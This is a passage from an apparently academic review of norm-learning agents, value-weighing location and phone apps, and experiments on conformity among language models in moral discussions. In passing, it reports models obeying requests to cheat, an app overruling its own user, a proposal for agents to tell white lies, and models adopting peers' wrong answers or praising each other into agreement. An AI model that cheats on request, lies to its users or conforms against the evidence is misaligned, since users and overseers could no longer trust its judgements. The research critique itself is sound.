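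The learner also believed in many rules that nobody was following. By the end it had found 83% of the five real rules, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the false rules were versions of a real rule with the wrong threshold, and others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so no agent ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that doing so was prohibited. A visitor to a real town could easily make the same mistake, because they can't always tell what people avoid from what never comes up.

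The researchers then let agents die and replaced them with newcomers. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded from the population even when they lived for 600 steps. An agent could learn a cleaner's duties only by watching the one other cleaner, whereas all five of its companions demonstrated a general prohibition. Every ten steps, the agents also chose again at random which uncertain rules to follow, so an agent could abandon a half-finished duty, leaving others even less to learn from.

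In a final experiment, three agents started with no established norms. Each occasionally tried out a rule it considered possible, and the others treated this as evidence that the rule existed. Over time they agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

The agents could agree so easily because each assumed that the others already knew the rules for certain, when they were guessing too. As the Moral Machine section showed, a majority is much weaker evidence when its members have copied each other. These agents ignore that difference, so one agent can try out a rule, see the others copy it, and mistake their copying for an established practice.

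### Copying, avoiding a penalty and accepting a norm

The owners in a town might all choose the wall setting for quite different reasons. One copies her neighbours, another is afraid they will shun her, and a third believes that owners ought to put pedestrians first. A survey of settings would show no difference, but the three would react differently to changes:

| | If the neighbours switch to the pedestrian setting | If nobody can find out her setting |
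|---|---|---|
| She copies others | She switches too | She keeps the wall, as long as she hears that others do |
| She avoids a penalty | She switches once they stop shunning people | She switches |
| She accepts the norm | She may keep the wall, at least for a while | She keeps the wall |

EMIL, a European research project of the late 2000s, tried to build these differences into simulated people. Its name stands for "Emergence in the Loop". In this loop, individual behaviour produces norms, which then change what goes on in individual minds. The researchers called this second process *immergence*.

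In EMIL's account, a simulated person first has to *recognise* a norm. She sees how others behave and hears what they demand, approve of and condemn. Participants in the fourth tunnel experiment had evidence only of how others behaved. With enough evidence, she comes to believe that people in her position are required to do something. *Adoption* is a separate step in which she makes compliance one of her goals. She may do this to escape punishment, to get along with others or because she considers the norm right. She can also recognise a norm and decide not to follow it. Once she recognises a norm, she may tell others about it, so norms can spread through what people say as well as what they do.

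The simulations in this section represent different parts of this process. Axelrod's simulated people have no beliefs about norms and inherit a tendency to cheat or punish. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents come closer to recognising norms, because the classifier predicts disapproval, but they comply only to avoid it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents recognise norms in detail, and they comply because of a built-in penalty for breaking any rule they believe in. The two researchers say they studied how agents learn the content of norms and left motivation aside, partly because designers can often give a machine whatever motive they like.

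That is reasonable for machines, but it limits what we can learn from the model about people, for whom motivation is usually the hard part. Neither team compared its agents with human participants. An experiment could use the table to separate the three motives. Researchers could tell participants what others chose, let those others fine them for some choices, and then remove the fines without announcing any change in what others do. Participants who had only been avoiding the fine should switch. The researchers could then report that the others had switched too, and see which participants still did not.

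### Bad norms spread too

Punishment, imitation and learning can spread bad norms as well as good ones, which is the most serious objection to using them as models of *moral* learning. Boyd and Richerson made this point about punishment in the title of a 1992 article, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

Punishment in Axelrod's game can also deter an act that helps everyone. The forbidden act might still gain a person 3 points but give everyone else a point instead of taking one away, like trading with a family the town has decided to shun when the trade makes everybody a little richer. If each of the others has a one-half chance of seeing it, the act still lowers her expected score once vengefulness (*V*) passes 3.5%, because the effect on others never enters her own score. The norm is even easier to enforce when her score is compared with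 the others'. She now gains only 2 + *V* relative to them and still loses 85.5*V*, so the act leaves her behind once vengefulness passes 2.4%, compared with 4.7% for the harmful act.

Learning agents can also pick up harmful norms. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that human drivers and self-driving cars could honk at bad driving, and that cars could learn local customs from a shared database of these sanctions. But if drivers in a city honk at anyone who stops for pedestrians, a classifier trained on their honking will classify stopping as wrong. The researchers accept that there may be games in which their agents would settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute many of their agents' useless norms to the built-in penalty for breaking rules, which can also stabilise harmful ones.

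Good and bad norms do not always have equal chances of spreading. When agents learn from their own rewards, they have a constant incentive to break a norm that hurts everyone. Groups in the berry game earned more on average with the classifier than without it. But this gives little protection to a minority. An all-red field is excellent for half the agents, while the other half miss out on the double reward they would get from green, and the agents who benefit have no reason to stop punishing green planters.

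For a simulation of people, the objection counts in the models' favour, as Vinitsky and colleagues argue, because human societies have kept up many cruel and useless norms. It is a much bigger problem for a personal agent that learns how to behave from the people or machines around it. A user's self-driving car, for example, might adopt the neighbours' prejudices. EMIL separates recognising a norm from adopting it, which would help, since a car could learn that drivers disapprove of stopping for pedestrians and stop anyway. But its designer would first have to give it some basis for deciding which norms to refuse, and a record of what other people punish can't provide one.

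## Location-sharing assistants that weigh their user's values against other people's

A personal agent could decide whether to refuse a norm by considering how each of its options would affect people. Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed such an agent in *Elessar*. It runs on a phone and decides who may see its user's location.

### Frank, his mother and his uncle

Frank is a student who likes the app and enjoys being noticed on it. He has promised his mother, Grace, to let her know where he is whenever he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. While they are together, sharing Frank's location can also reveal Harold's. The app can share Frank's location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

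Ajmeri and colleagues divide the app's information into three models:

- The user model contains the goals and values of Frank and of anyone else the app's actions affect.
- The world model describes the context, such as the place, the companions and what they are doing.
- The social model contains the norms that apply and the sanctions for breaking them.

Each norm links two people. Frank's promise to Grace is a *commitment* that applies when he is away from home. Harold's demand is a *prohibition*, which rules out an action instead of requiring one. Neither has to be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because nobody outside the family needs to expect anything of Frank.

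The app can break both norms. They affect its decision only through the numbers that describe how well each option serves each person's values.

### Ranking the three options

To choose an option, the app uses VIKOR, a method for making decisions with several conflicting criteria. Each criterion here is one value of one person. The app considers pleasure, privacy, recognition and security for both Frank and Harold, which makes eight criteria. Four of them come out the same whatever the app does, so only the other four affect the ranking:

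| | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Share with everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share with common friends | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Share with Grace only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Ajmeri and colleagues made up these numbers as an illustration, and some are odd. For example, Frank is least secure when only his mother knows where he is, and Harold loses as much privacy from sharing with friends as from sharing publicly, which he prohibited.

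The app first converts each number into a weighted loss:

loss = weight × (best − actual) / (best − worst),

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest numbers in that column. If the app shares with everyone, Frank's loss of security is 1 × (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0) = 0.5, and Harold's loss of privacy is 4 × (1.5 − 0) / (1.5 − 0) = 4.

The total of an option's losses is *S*, and its largest single loss is *R*. The app then rescales both so that the best option scores 0 and the worst scores 1, and mixes them:

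*Q* = *k* × (rescaled *S*) + (1 − *k*) × (rescaled *R*).

A *k* of 1 would consider only the total loss, and a *k* of 0 only the largest loss. With *k* = 0.5, the results are:

| | Pleasure | Recognition | Security | Harold's privacy | *S* | *R* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

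For the last row, *Q* is 0.5 × (5 − 4.5) / (6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.17. This is the lowest *Q*, so the app shares only with Grace. That keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition.

### How easily the answer changes

If *k* were above 0.75, the app would share with everyone. The result also depends on a threshold, *h*, which reflects the user's attitude to risk. An option that is not best on both *S* and *R* has to beat the runner-up by at least *h*. The gap here is 0.33, so with an *h* of 0.4 the app could pick either "Grace only" or "everyone", even though Harold prohibited sharing with everyone.

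The last-ranked option, "common friends", also affects the result. If the designer removed it, *S* would be 4 for sharing with everyone and 5 for sharing only with Grace. After rescaling, each of these two options would be best on one measure and worst on the other, so both would have a *Q* of 0.5.

Frank could also exaggerate how much he values pleasure. Users set their own weights, and in the example Harold's add up to 7 and Frank's to 6. If Frank raised his weight on pleasure from 2 to 5, sharing with everyone would have the lowest *S* and the lowest *R*, and the app would publish his location. Giving everyone the same number of points to distribute would limit this, though Frank could still put most of his on pleasure.

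### Is the result Rawlsian?

Ajmeri and colleagues say the method follows the *maximin* principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. They contrast this with utilitarianism, which maximises total utility. But *R* measures the largest loss on a single value, and a person can lose on several values at once. When the app shares only with Grace, Frank loses 5 in all, which is more than the 4 that Harold loses under either of the other options.

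The same is true if we look at how well off each person ends up. In their simulation, a person's utility is a weighted sum of the original numbers, as in the Moral Machine models. Over all eight values, this gives:

| | Frank's utility | Harold's utility | The worse-off person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Grace only | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

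The app's choice would therefore be wrong under maximin and right under utilitarianism. The researchers also say that minimising *S* maximises total utility, but here sharing with everyone has the lowest *S*, while sharing only with Grace has the highest total. The rescaling causes this by shrinking Harold's loss of privacy from 6 to 4.

Even if *R* measured the right thing, *Q* would trade it off against the total, whereas maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority. *R* also has a different origin, as a measure of regret for which the researchers cite a 1951 article on statistical decisions. Rawls (1974) warned in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things".

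Rawls's theory is also about a different subject, the *basic structure* of society, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes as its main political and social institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* contrasts him with utilitarians, who apply one principle to everything from individual actions to constitutions. Whether a teenager's phone should post his location is a question about an individual action, not about society's main institutions.

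This objection is weaker than the one about *R*. Some philosophers think Rawls had no good reason to exempt individual choices. And if millions of phones decided by the same formula, the formula would start to look like an institution. But we would then have to judge it by how people fare over many decisions, since somebody who loses in Times Square may win the next day.

### A simulated society of students

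Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about their attitudes to privacy and about sharing their location in eight situations, including a graduation, a night hike, a hurricane and a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre. The students chose whether to share with everyone, friends, companions or nobody, then answered again after reading which values each choice would promote or harm.

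The simulation had 580 users, ten for each student, who moved between the eight places at random. Each had an app that acted for them. The researchers compared Elessar with three other ways of choosing a policy:

| How the app chooses | Average utility | Lowest utility in an interaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Its own user's preferences only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
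| The most restrictive policy anyone wants | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| The most common preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

(Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period.)

Elessar raised the average by only about 2% compared with following the most common preference, but it halved the losses of the people who fared worst. The most restrictive policy did worst on all three measures, probably because some users, such as those stuck in a hurricane, badly need to be found.

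The researchers repeated the comparison in societies where most users were cautious, conscientious or casual about privacy. Elessar had the best worst case in all three. It also had the highest average in the first two, while in the casual society the most common preference was slightly ahead, at 1.387 to 1.383. (In their discussion, the researchers say that majority voting had the highest average in the cautious society, but their results show 1.200 for voting and 1.253 for Elessar.)

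These results are less impressive than they look, because Elessar decides using the same students' preferences that determine its scores. An app that considers everyone's preferences should do well on such a measure. No real user received a decision from the app. A better test would be to install the app on the phones of groups of friends and ask each of them afterwards whether they were happy with what it shared.

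The published averages also combine users with their companions, so we can't tell how much an app's own user gives up. Frank gives up a lot, since sharing only with Grace is his worst option for pleasure, recognition and security. Language models usually obeyed principals who asked them to cheat, whereas this app can overrule its principal to benefit someone who never installed it. Frank may accept that if Harold's app does the same for him. But he would do better still if his app served only him while everyone else's kept weighing other people's values. Gogoll and Müller saw the same temptation in the car owner's choice. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents could exploit ethical ones, and suggest that sanctions or simulated guilt might help.

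### Nobody's values change

Harold's values affect what Frank's app does, but not Frank's own values. Frank's weight for pleasure stays at 2 however many times he meets his uncle. Caticha and Vicente's simulated people, by contrast, adjust their moral weights whenever a neighbour expresses a judgement.

Elessar therefore involves no peer influence on its users. In real life, Harold might convince Frank that privacy matters, or Frank might keep quiet about their meeting to avoid an argument. The app reaches the same outcome by calculation, and Frank may never learn that Harold objected. If apps like this became common, people might have fewer chances to influence one another, because software would settle their disagreements before they noticed them.

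A modeller could add social influence by moving each user's weights a little towards those of the companions whose preferences prevailed. The survey can't be used to estimate how far the weights should move, because between their two answers the students learned which values each choice would affect, but not what other students preferred.

### Explaining why you broke a norm

People who break a norm often explain why, and others may then decide that they would have done the same. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo et al., 2018) modelled this two years before Elessar. Its framework, Poros, controls whether a phone rings.

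Each simulated user belongs to a family, a group of friends and a group of co-workers, and moves between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. One set of norms depends on the place, such as ignoring calls in a meeting. Another depends on the caller, such as always answering family. These conflict when a relative calls during a meeting. The researchers compared three kinds of agent:

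- Fixed agents follow the norms they start with and toss a coin when two norms conflict.
- Sanctioning agents learn from past sanctions which choice works out better, but still judge others by the original norms.
- Poros agents also learn, and they tell the people nearby who is calling and whether it is urgent. Those people work out what they would have done in that situation and sanction the agent only if they would have acted differently.

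In a society of 1,000 agents with large social circles, the results were:

| | Payoff per call | Agents who saw the action as complying with the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.56 | 52.7% |
| Sanctioning | 1.21 | 63.5% |
| Poros | 2.19 | 83.2% |

Part of the rise in payoff follows from how the researchers defined it. Suppose someone in a meeting answers an urgent call from her family. A bystander loses 1 point in the first two societies, but in the Poros society a bystander who would have answered too gains 1 point, although the interruption is just as loud. A good excuse makes people less annoyed by an interruption, but it seldom makes them glad of it. The second column is better evidence, since it shows that agents approved of more actions once they knew the reasons for them.

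The agents always tell the whole truth. The researchers acknowledge that this could threaten the privacy the system is meant to protect, and suggest that later versions might reveal less or even tell white lies. One of their examples is a father who says his son is in hospital when the son is actually in drug rehabilitation.

They also varied how much the agents cared about others. When agents gave bystanders more weight than themselves, they ignored calls they should have answered, and the average payoff in the Poros society fell to −0.14. Selfish agents answered nearly every call and had an average payoff of 2.13. The payoffs may not be strictly comparable because the two societies weight people differently, but approval was also much lower among the considerate agents, at 48% compared with 82%. The considerate agents focused on the people in the room and neglected the caller, whose interests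 usually matched their own user's. An assistant that weighs other people's values can therefore do harm if it gives too much weight to the people nearby.

### Reasons chosen to suit the listener

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) tested more selective explanations in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*. They simulated a pandemic in which 200 agents decide whether to wear a mask. Half value only health, and the rest value only freedom. When two agents meet, each explains its choice, and the other accepts the explanation if its own rules would support the same choice.

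In one society, the agents share all their information, and in another, they share the rule behind their decision. In the third, called Exanna, they share the rule but leave out private details unrelated to either agent's values. For instance, an agent with eczema could tell a health-minded colleague that the office is safe without mentioning the eczema.

| | Share everything | Share the rule | Exanna |
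|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |

The agents withheld a quarter of their private information and still persuaded more of their listeners than agents that shared everything, though acceptance rose by only two percentage points. When Tzeng and colleagues gave the agents a mixture of both values, the gain was similar but no longer statistically significant.

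The results suggest that much of the higher payoff came from freedom-loving agents giving in to others. These agents received more negative feedback in Exanna at first, and some soon began to act against their own goals. Overall they did so in 9% of cases, compared with 6% in the other two societies. Their payoff for their own actions fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94, while that of the health-minded agents stayed at 0.63. Both groups were happier with what they saw others do.

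Here, peers influence choices through disapproval. The freedom-loving agents still gave freedom a weight of 1 and health a weight of 0, so the explanations never changed their values. Real explanations might change them, since Kelly and colleagues found that peers influenced moral judgements more when they gave reasons.

Fitting reasons to the listener also has a drawback that the payoffs don't include. When two freedom-loving agents meet, neither mentions the risk of infection, because neither values health. They agree more easily, but each may miss a fact that would matter to anyone else they meet that day.

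### Building a fairness test into learning

Elessar's designers supply the norms, and the app decides how to act on them. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) wanted agents that develop fair norms themselves. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, they argue that agents that learn from existing behaviour may copy its injustices. Their RAWL·E agents therefore also follow a principle that doesn't come from observing others.

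Four agents collect berries and can eat them or throw them to one another. In one version, each agent can pick berries only on its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. An agent's well-being depends on its health and the berries it carries. After each action, the agent checks the lowest well-being in the group. It receives a bonus of 0.4 if its action raised that minimum, and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised it but didn't.

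This is enough to make throwing a berry more rewarding than eating it when the throw would help the worst-off agent. Before any bonus or penalty, an agent gets 0.8 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. If throwing it would help the worst-off agent, the agent gets 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing it and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating it. Agents in the comparison group get 1 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, with no bonus or penalty, so eating always brings them more immediate reward.

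A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. Both groups learned norms of throwing berries, but the RAWL·E agents used them more often and in a wider range of situations. On the allotments, the averages over 2,000 runs were:

| | Comparison group | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
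| Berries eaten by the agent who ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of a run, out of 50 steps | 47.4 | 48.2 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in berries eaten. The worst-off agents therefore carried more food or stayed healthier, but it is not clear that they ate more. In a second version, short agents could reach only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. The differences were in the same direction, but the gains in well-being were smaller.

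The comparison is flawed because Woodgate and colleagues lowered the reward for eating from 1 to 0.8 in the RAWL·E group. They did this so that its agents wouldn't earn more overall, but it also makes throwing more attractive relative to eating, so some of the generosity may come from the lower reward rather than the fairness test. A third group with the lower reward and no test would show how much. The published settings also seem to contain a mistake. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step can't die within 50 steps, yet some runs ended early, which happens only when all four agents have died.

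A follow-up gives more reason for caution. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) trained separate groups on different principles in another berry game, where each agent can collect only one colour:

| Principle | Berries of the worst-off agent | Total berries |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 2.06 | 69.1 |
| Utilitarianism (raise the total) | 1.96 | 77.1 |
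| Maximin (raise the minimum) | 2.09 | 79.5 |
| Egalitarianism (reduce differences) | 3.23 | 65.8 |
| The last three combined | 2.81 | 78.6 |

The maximin agents were meant to raise the minimum, but they barely improved it compared with egoists. They did produce the highest total, which was the utilitarians' goal. A designer can't assume that rewarding agents for following a principle will produce the outcome the principle is meant to produce. A simple average of three rewards did better than most single principles here, but the researchers call these results preliminary, and it may work less well elsewhere.

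These agents also have the advantage of seeing exactly how well off everyone is. Frank's app would have to ask Harold or guess from his past choices, and if it asked, Harold would have the same reason to exaggerate as Frank does.

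## Language models that discuss moral dilemmas in groups

Frank's app calculates a compromise from the numbers that describe each person's values, without exchanging arguments with Harold's app. Language models can exchange arguments, so researchers have put several copies of one model into a conversation about a dilemma and recorded whether their judgements changed. These copies don't act on anyone's behalf, and they are simulated people only if somebody treats them as substitutes for humans.

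### Six rounds on one dilemma

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six large language models (LLMs): OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and QwQ. Qwen3 and QwQ are reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Each group consisted of two or three copies of the same model.

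In the solo condition, a copy of a language model read about somebody's decision in a dilemma, wrote an argument and rated how acceptable the decision was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, the copies discussed the decision in turns for six rounds. The researchers told them that the goal was consensus, and asked each copy to respond to the discussion, adjust its opinion if the arguments warranted it and finish with a rating. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private argument and gave a final rating, which the others supposedly wouldn't see.

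The main set of dilemmas included *personal* ones, in which someone harms a victim directly, such as by pushing him, and *impersonal* ones, in which someone causes the harm through something like a switch. A higher rating means more approval of the utilitarian choice.

The researchers published one discussion in full. A doctor in an occupied country will kill both of a parent's children in experiments unless the parent hands over one of them. Two copies rated the decision to hand one over:

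| | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Second copy | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two copies began by disapproving and talked each other into approval, which neither the averaging rule nor Caticha and Vicente's learning rule could produce. Averaging would have settled their ratings between 2 and 3. Under Caticha and Vicente's rule, two neighbours who both disapprove make each other disapprove more. In nearly every turn, a copy praised the other's contribution, restated it and kept or raised its own rating. In round 2, the second copy introduced the idea of "moral resilience", and both repeated it until the end.

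### How far the ratings moved

One discussion could be unusual, but the ratings also rose on average. Keshmirian and colleagues estimate the shift in log-odds, which are hard to picture. Suppose a model on its own rates a decision 4 or higher in 30% of trials. The last column shows what that share would become in a group:

| Model | Shift in log-odds | 30% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 69% |
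| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was statistically significant only in groups of three. With all six models combined, the shift was 0.59 for personal dilemmas and was not significant for impersonal ones. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

Much of this movement may be toward weaker disapproval rather than approval. When the models rated personal dilemmas alone, their average ratings ranged from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ), all below the neutral 4.

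The shift also depended on whether the harm came from acting or from failing to act. In a separate set of dilemmas, Qwen3 and QwQ groups approved more of harmful actions than single copies did, while Qwen2.5 groups approved less. For harmful omissions, Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 groups moved against the utilitarian option. (The published figures for Qwen3 and QwQ on harmful actions are identical in every column, so one row is probably a copying mistake.)

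The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The statistical model has a term for each dilemma but none for each discussion. Ratings from the same discussion depend on one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Also, three of the six models are from one developer, and all six learned from large collections of text that presumably overlap. This weakens Keshmirian and colleagues' argument that an effect in six models is unlikely to come from particular training data.

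### Explanations for the shift

Human groups also tend to accept more harm to benefit the many than individuals do. Keshmirian and colleagues review several proposed reasons, including clearer reasoning in groups, less stress and a feeling of connection between members. The most recent study they cite found that groups cared more about consequences, while their respect for norms and reluctance to act stayed the same. Keshmirian and colleagues examined whether the same is true of models.

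They first used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separates willingness to harm someone for a good end (*instrumental harm*) from equal concern for strangers and friends (*impartial beneficence*). According to the text, groups became more impartial. But the results table, as labelled, shows five of the six models becoming less impartial and five becoming more willing to harm. Reversing the signs would make the table match the text on impartiality, but it would also show the groups becoming less willing to harm, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

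Next they used the CNI questionnaire (named after consequences, norms and inaction), which separately varies whether an action has the better outcome and whether it breaks a norm. With all models combined, the only actions that groups approved of more were those that both had the better outcome and broke no norm. Keshmirian and colleagues interpreted this as greater sensitivity to consequences, as in humans. But the models differed a good deal. GPT-4.1 groups, for example, became more willing to break a norm when doing so produced the better outcome.

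The researchers also interpret the signs of these results inconsistently. They describe a positive coefficient for GPT-4.1 and negative ones for QwQ and Llama 3.3 as the same kind of increase. They also say that Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, but they put these decisions in a category they had defined as having the best outcomes. Their claim that model groups shift for different reasons than human groups rests largely on these two questionnaires, so it needs a corrected analysis before anyone builds on it.

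A program that labels emotions in text classed 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments as mainly expressing disgust. A second such program classed 12% of solo arguments and 33% of group arguments as mainly expressing approval. This is consistent with the idea that groups feel less distress, but copies of a model that open each turn by complimenting one another will score high on approval whatever position they take on the dilemma.

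None of these tests addresses the simpler possibility that a single copy would also have changed its rating if asked repeatedly. The solo copies answered only once, while the grouped copies reconsidered their ratings many times, read pages of argument and were told to agree.

### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often that happens. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 answers. For each answer, they ran three follow-ups from the same starting point:

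| What the copy received before answering again | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Only a request to reconsider | 37% |
| The other four copies' answers | 47% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 51% |

Anyone who ran only the second follow-up would have seen 2,436 changed answers and might have blamed them all on the peers. Scaled down to 100 changed answers, they divide up as follows:

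| When the same copy reconsidered alone | When it saw the others' answers | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It changed its answer | It changed its answer | 55 |
| It kept its answer | It switched to an answer a peer had given | 39 |
| It kept its answer | It switched to an answer no peer had given | 6 |

After we subtract the 55, at most 45 changes are left to attribute to the peers, and only 39 of them look like conformity. (The peers might still have influenced *which* new answer some of the 55 switched to.)

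Subtracting the totals gives a smaller number, 21, because for every 100 answers that changed after the copies saw their peers' answers, 79 changed on reconsideration alone. The two methods differ because 24 of those 79 answers did not change when the copy saw the others' answers, so peers apparently prevented some changes as well as causing others. The figure of 39 is better for measuring how often models adopt a peer's answer, and 21 is better for measuring how much less stable answers become overall.

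Even 39 may be too high, because Hao and colleagues counted an answer as stable if it stayed the same after one request to reconsider, and it might have changed after a second. On another set of questions, GPT-4o gave different answers to identical prompts in 22% of comparisons. Asking the models to reconsider a second time would show how many of the 39 are noise.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% after seeing its peers' responses, so subtracting the first rate from the second would give a negative number. In a separate check, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to "answer again" and 17% when asked to "reconsider".

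Keshmirian and colleagues' groups need a control of this kind because random changes alone could raise the average when each new rating starts from the last one on a scale with limits. A rating of 2 can fall by one point but rise by five, so a series of random adjustments tends to drift towards the middle. Drift would also help to explain why the ratings of impersonal harm didn't move, if models rate it closer to the middle to begin with. Drift can't easily explain ratings that pass the middle and reach 6 or 7, as in the discussion about the two children. The researchers could test for drift by having a single copy of a model rate each dilemma six times while rereading its own earlier arguments.

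### Do arguments persuade models?

In 487 cases in Hao and colleagues' main experiment, a copy of the model kept its answer both when it reconsidered and when it saw its peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer once it read their reasoning. Of these switches, 146 corrected a mistake, 166 introduced one and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The arguments evidently had some influence of their own, but they didn't reliably improve the answers.

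Hao and colleagues then varied how a single peer presented a wrong answer. They used cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary discussions:

| How the peer presented a wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| With an assertion that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
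| With general text that doesn't address the question | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| With a plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The figures are the share of trials in which the model adopted the wrong answer. A specific argument worked best on all three models, which suggests informational influence. GPT-4o also adopted the wrong answer more often when given text that only sounded like reasoning. This is worrying for discussions of dilemmas, where models can repeat a phrase such as "moral resilience" for pages without adding a reason, and there is no answer key to check them against.

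### To be right or to fit in

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tests for normative influence. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had models vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no correct answer. They assigned each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several others preferred the other. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, with 120 runs per condition.

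To detect normative influence, the researchers compared a secret ballot with one in which everyone would see the model's name and vote. The two prompts differed in a single sentence. Four of the six models, all but GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, followed their peers more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 also began to follow its peers when the researchers added that the vote would count in a performance review, or that the same team would keep working together.

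Bito and colleagues tested for informational influence by comparing peers who had seen the room's wall colour and lighting with peers who hadn't. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B followed the better-informed peers more.

This is a good counterpart to Deutsch and Gerard's partitions, but the 120 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The researchers set most of the models to give nearly the same answer every time, so the runs were closer to one result repeated than to 120 independent results. The preference was also an assigned liking for apples, with little at stake, and a model that readily gives that up may not give up an objection to killing.

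It is also unclear what "normative" influence means for a language model, which can't be lonely or embarrassed after a vote. The model may have learned from human writing that people go along with colleagues in public. The reason for its conformity hardly matters to a company running a group of models, since a public vote changes the outcome either way. But researchers using models to study people have to ask whether the model is doing more than reproducing a pattern from that writing.

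If the copies in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment had raised their ratings only to conform to the group, their private ratings should have fallen back towards the solo level. In the published discussion they didn't, and one rose to 7, higher than any rating either copy had given in the conversation. But each copy reread the whole conversation, including its own public ratings, before it answered privately, so it may have stayed consistent with what it had already said. Removing the copy's own earlier turns from the private prompt would help to separate these explanations.

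### Whose majority it is

People conform less to a group they don't belong to. According to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the same is true of language models, though the effect is smaller. They showed each of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer to a question with one right answer. In the control condition, nobody had a group label. Otherwise, the peers either shared the model's label or had a different one:

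| | No labels | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three kinds of label | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Group Blue or Group Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Same or different model family | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average, with written reasoning first | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

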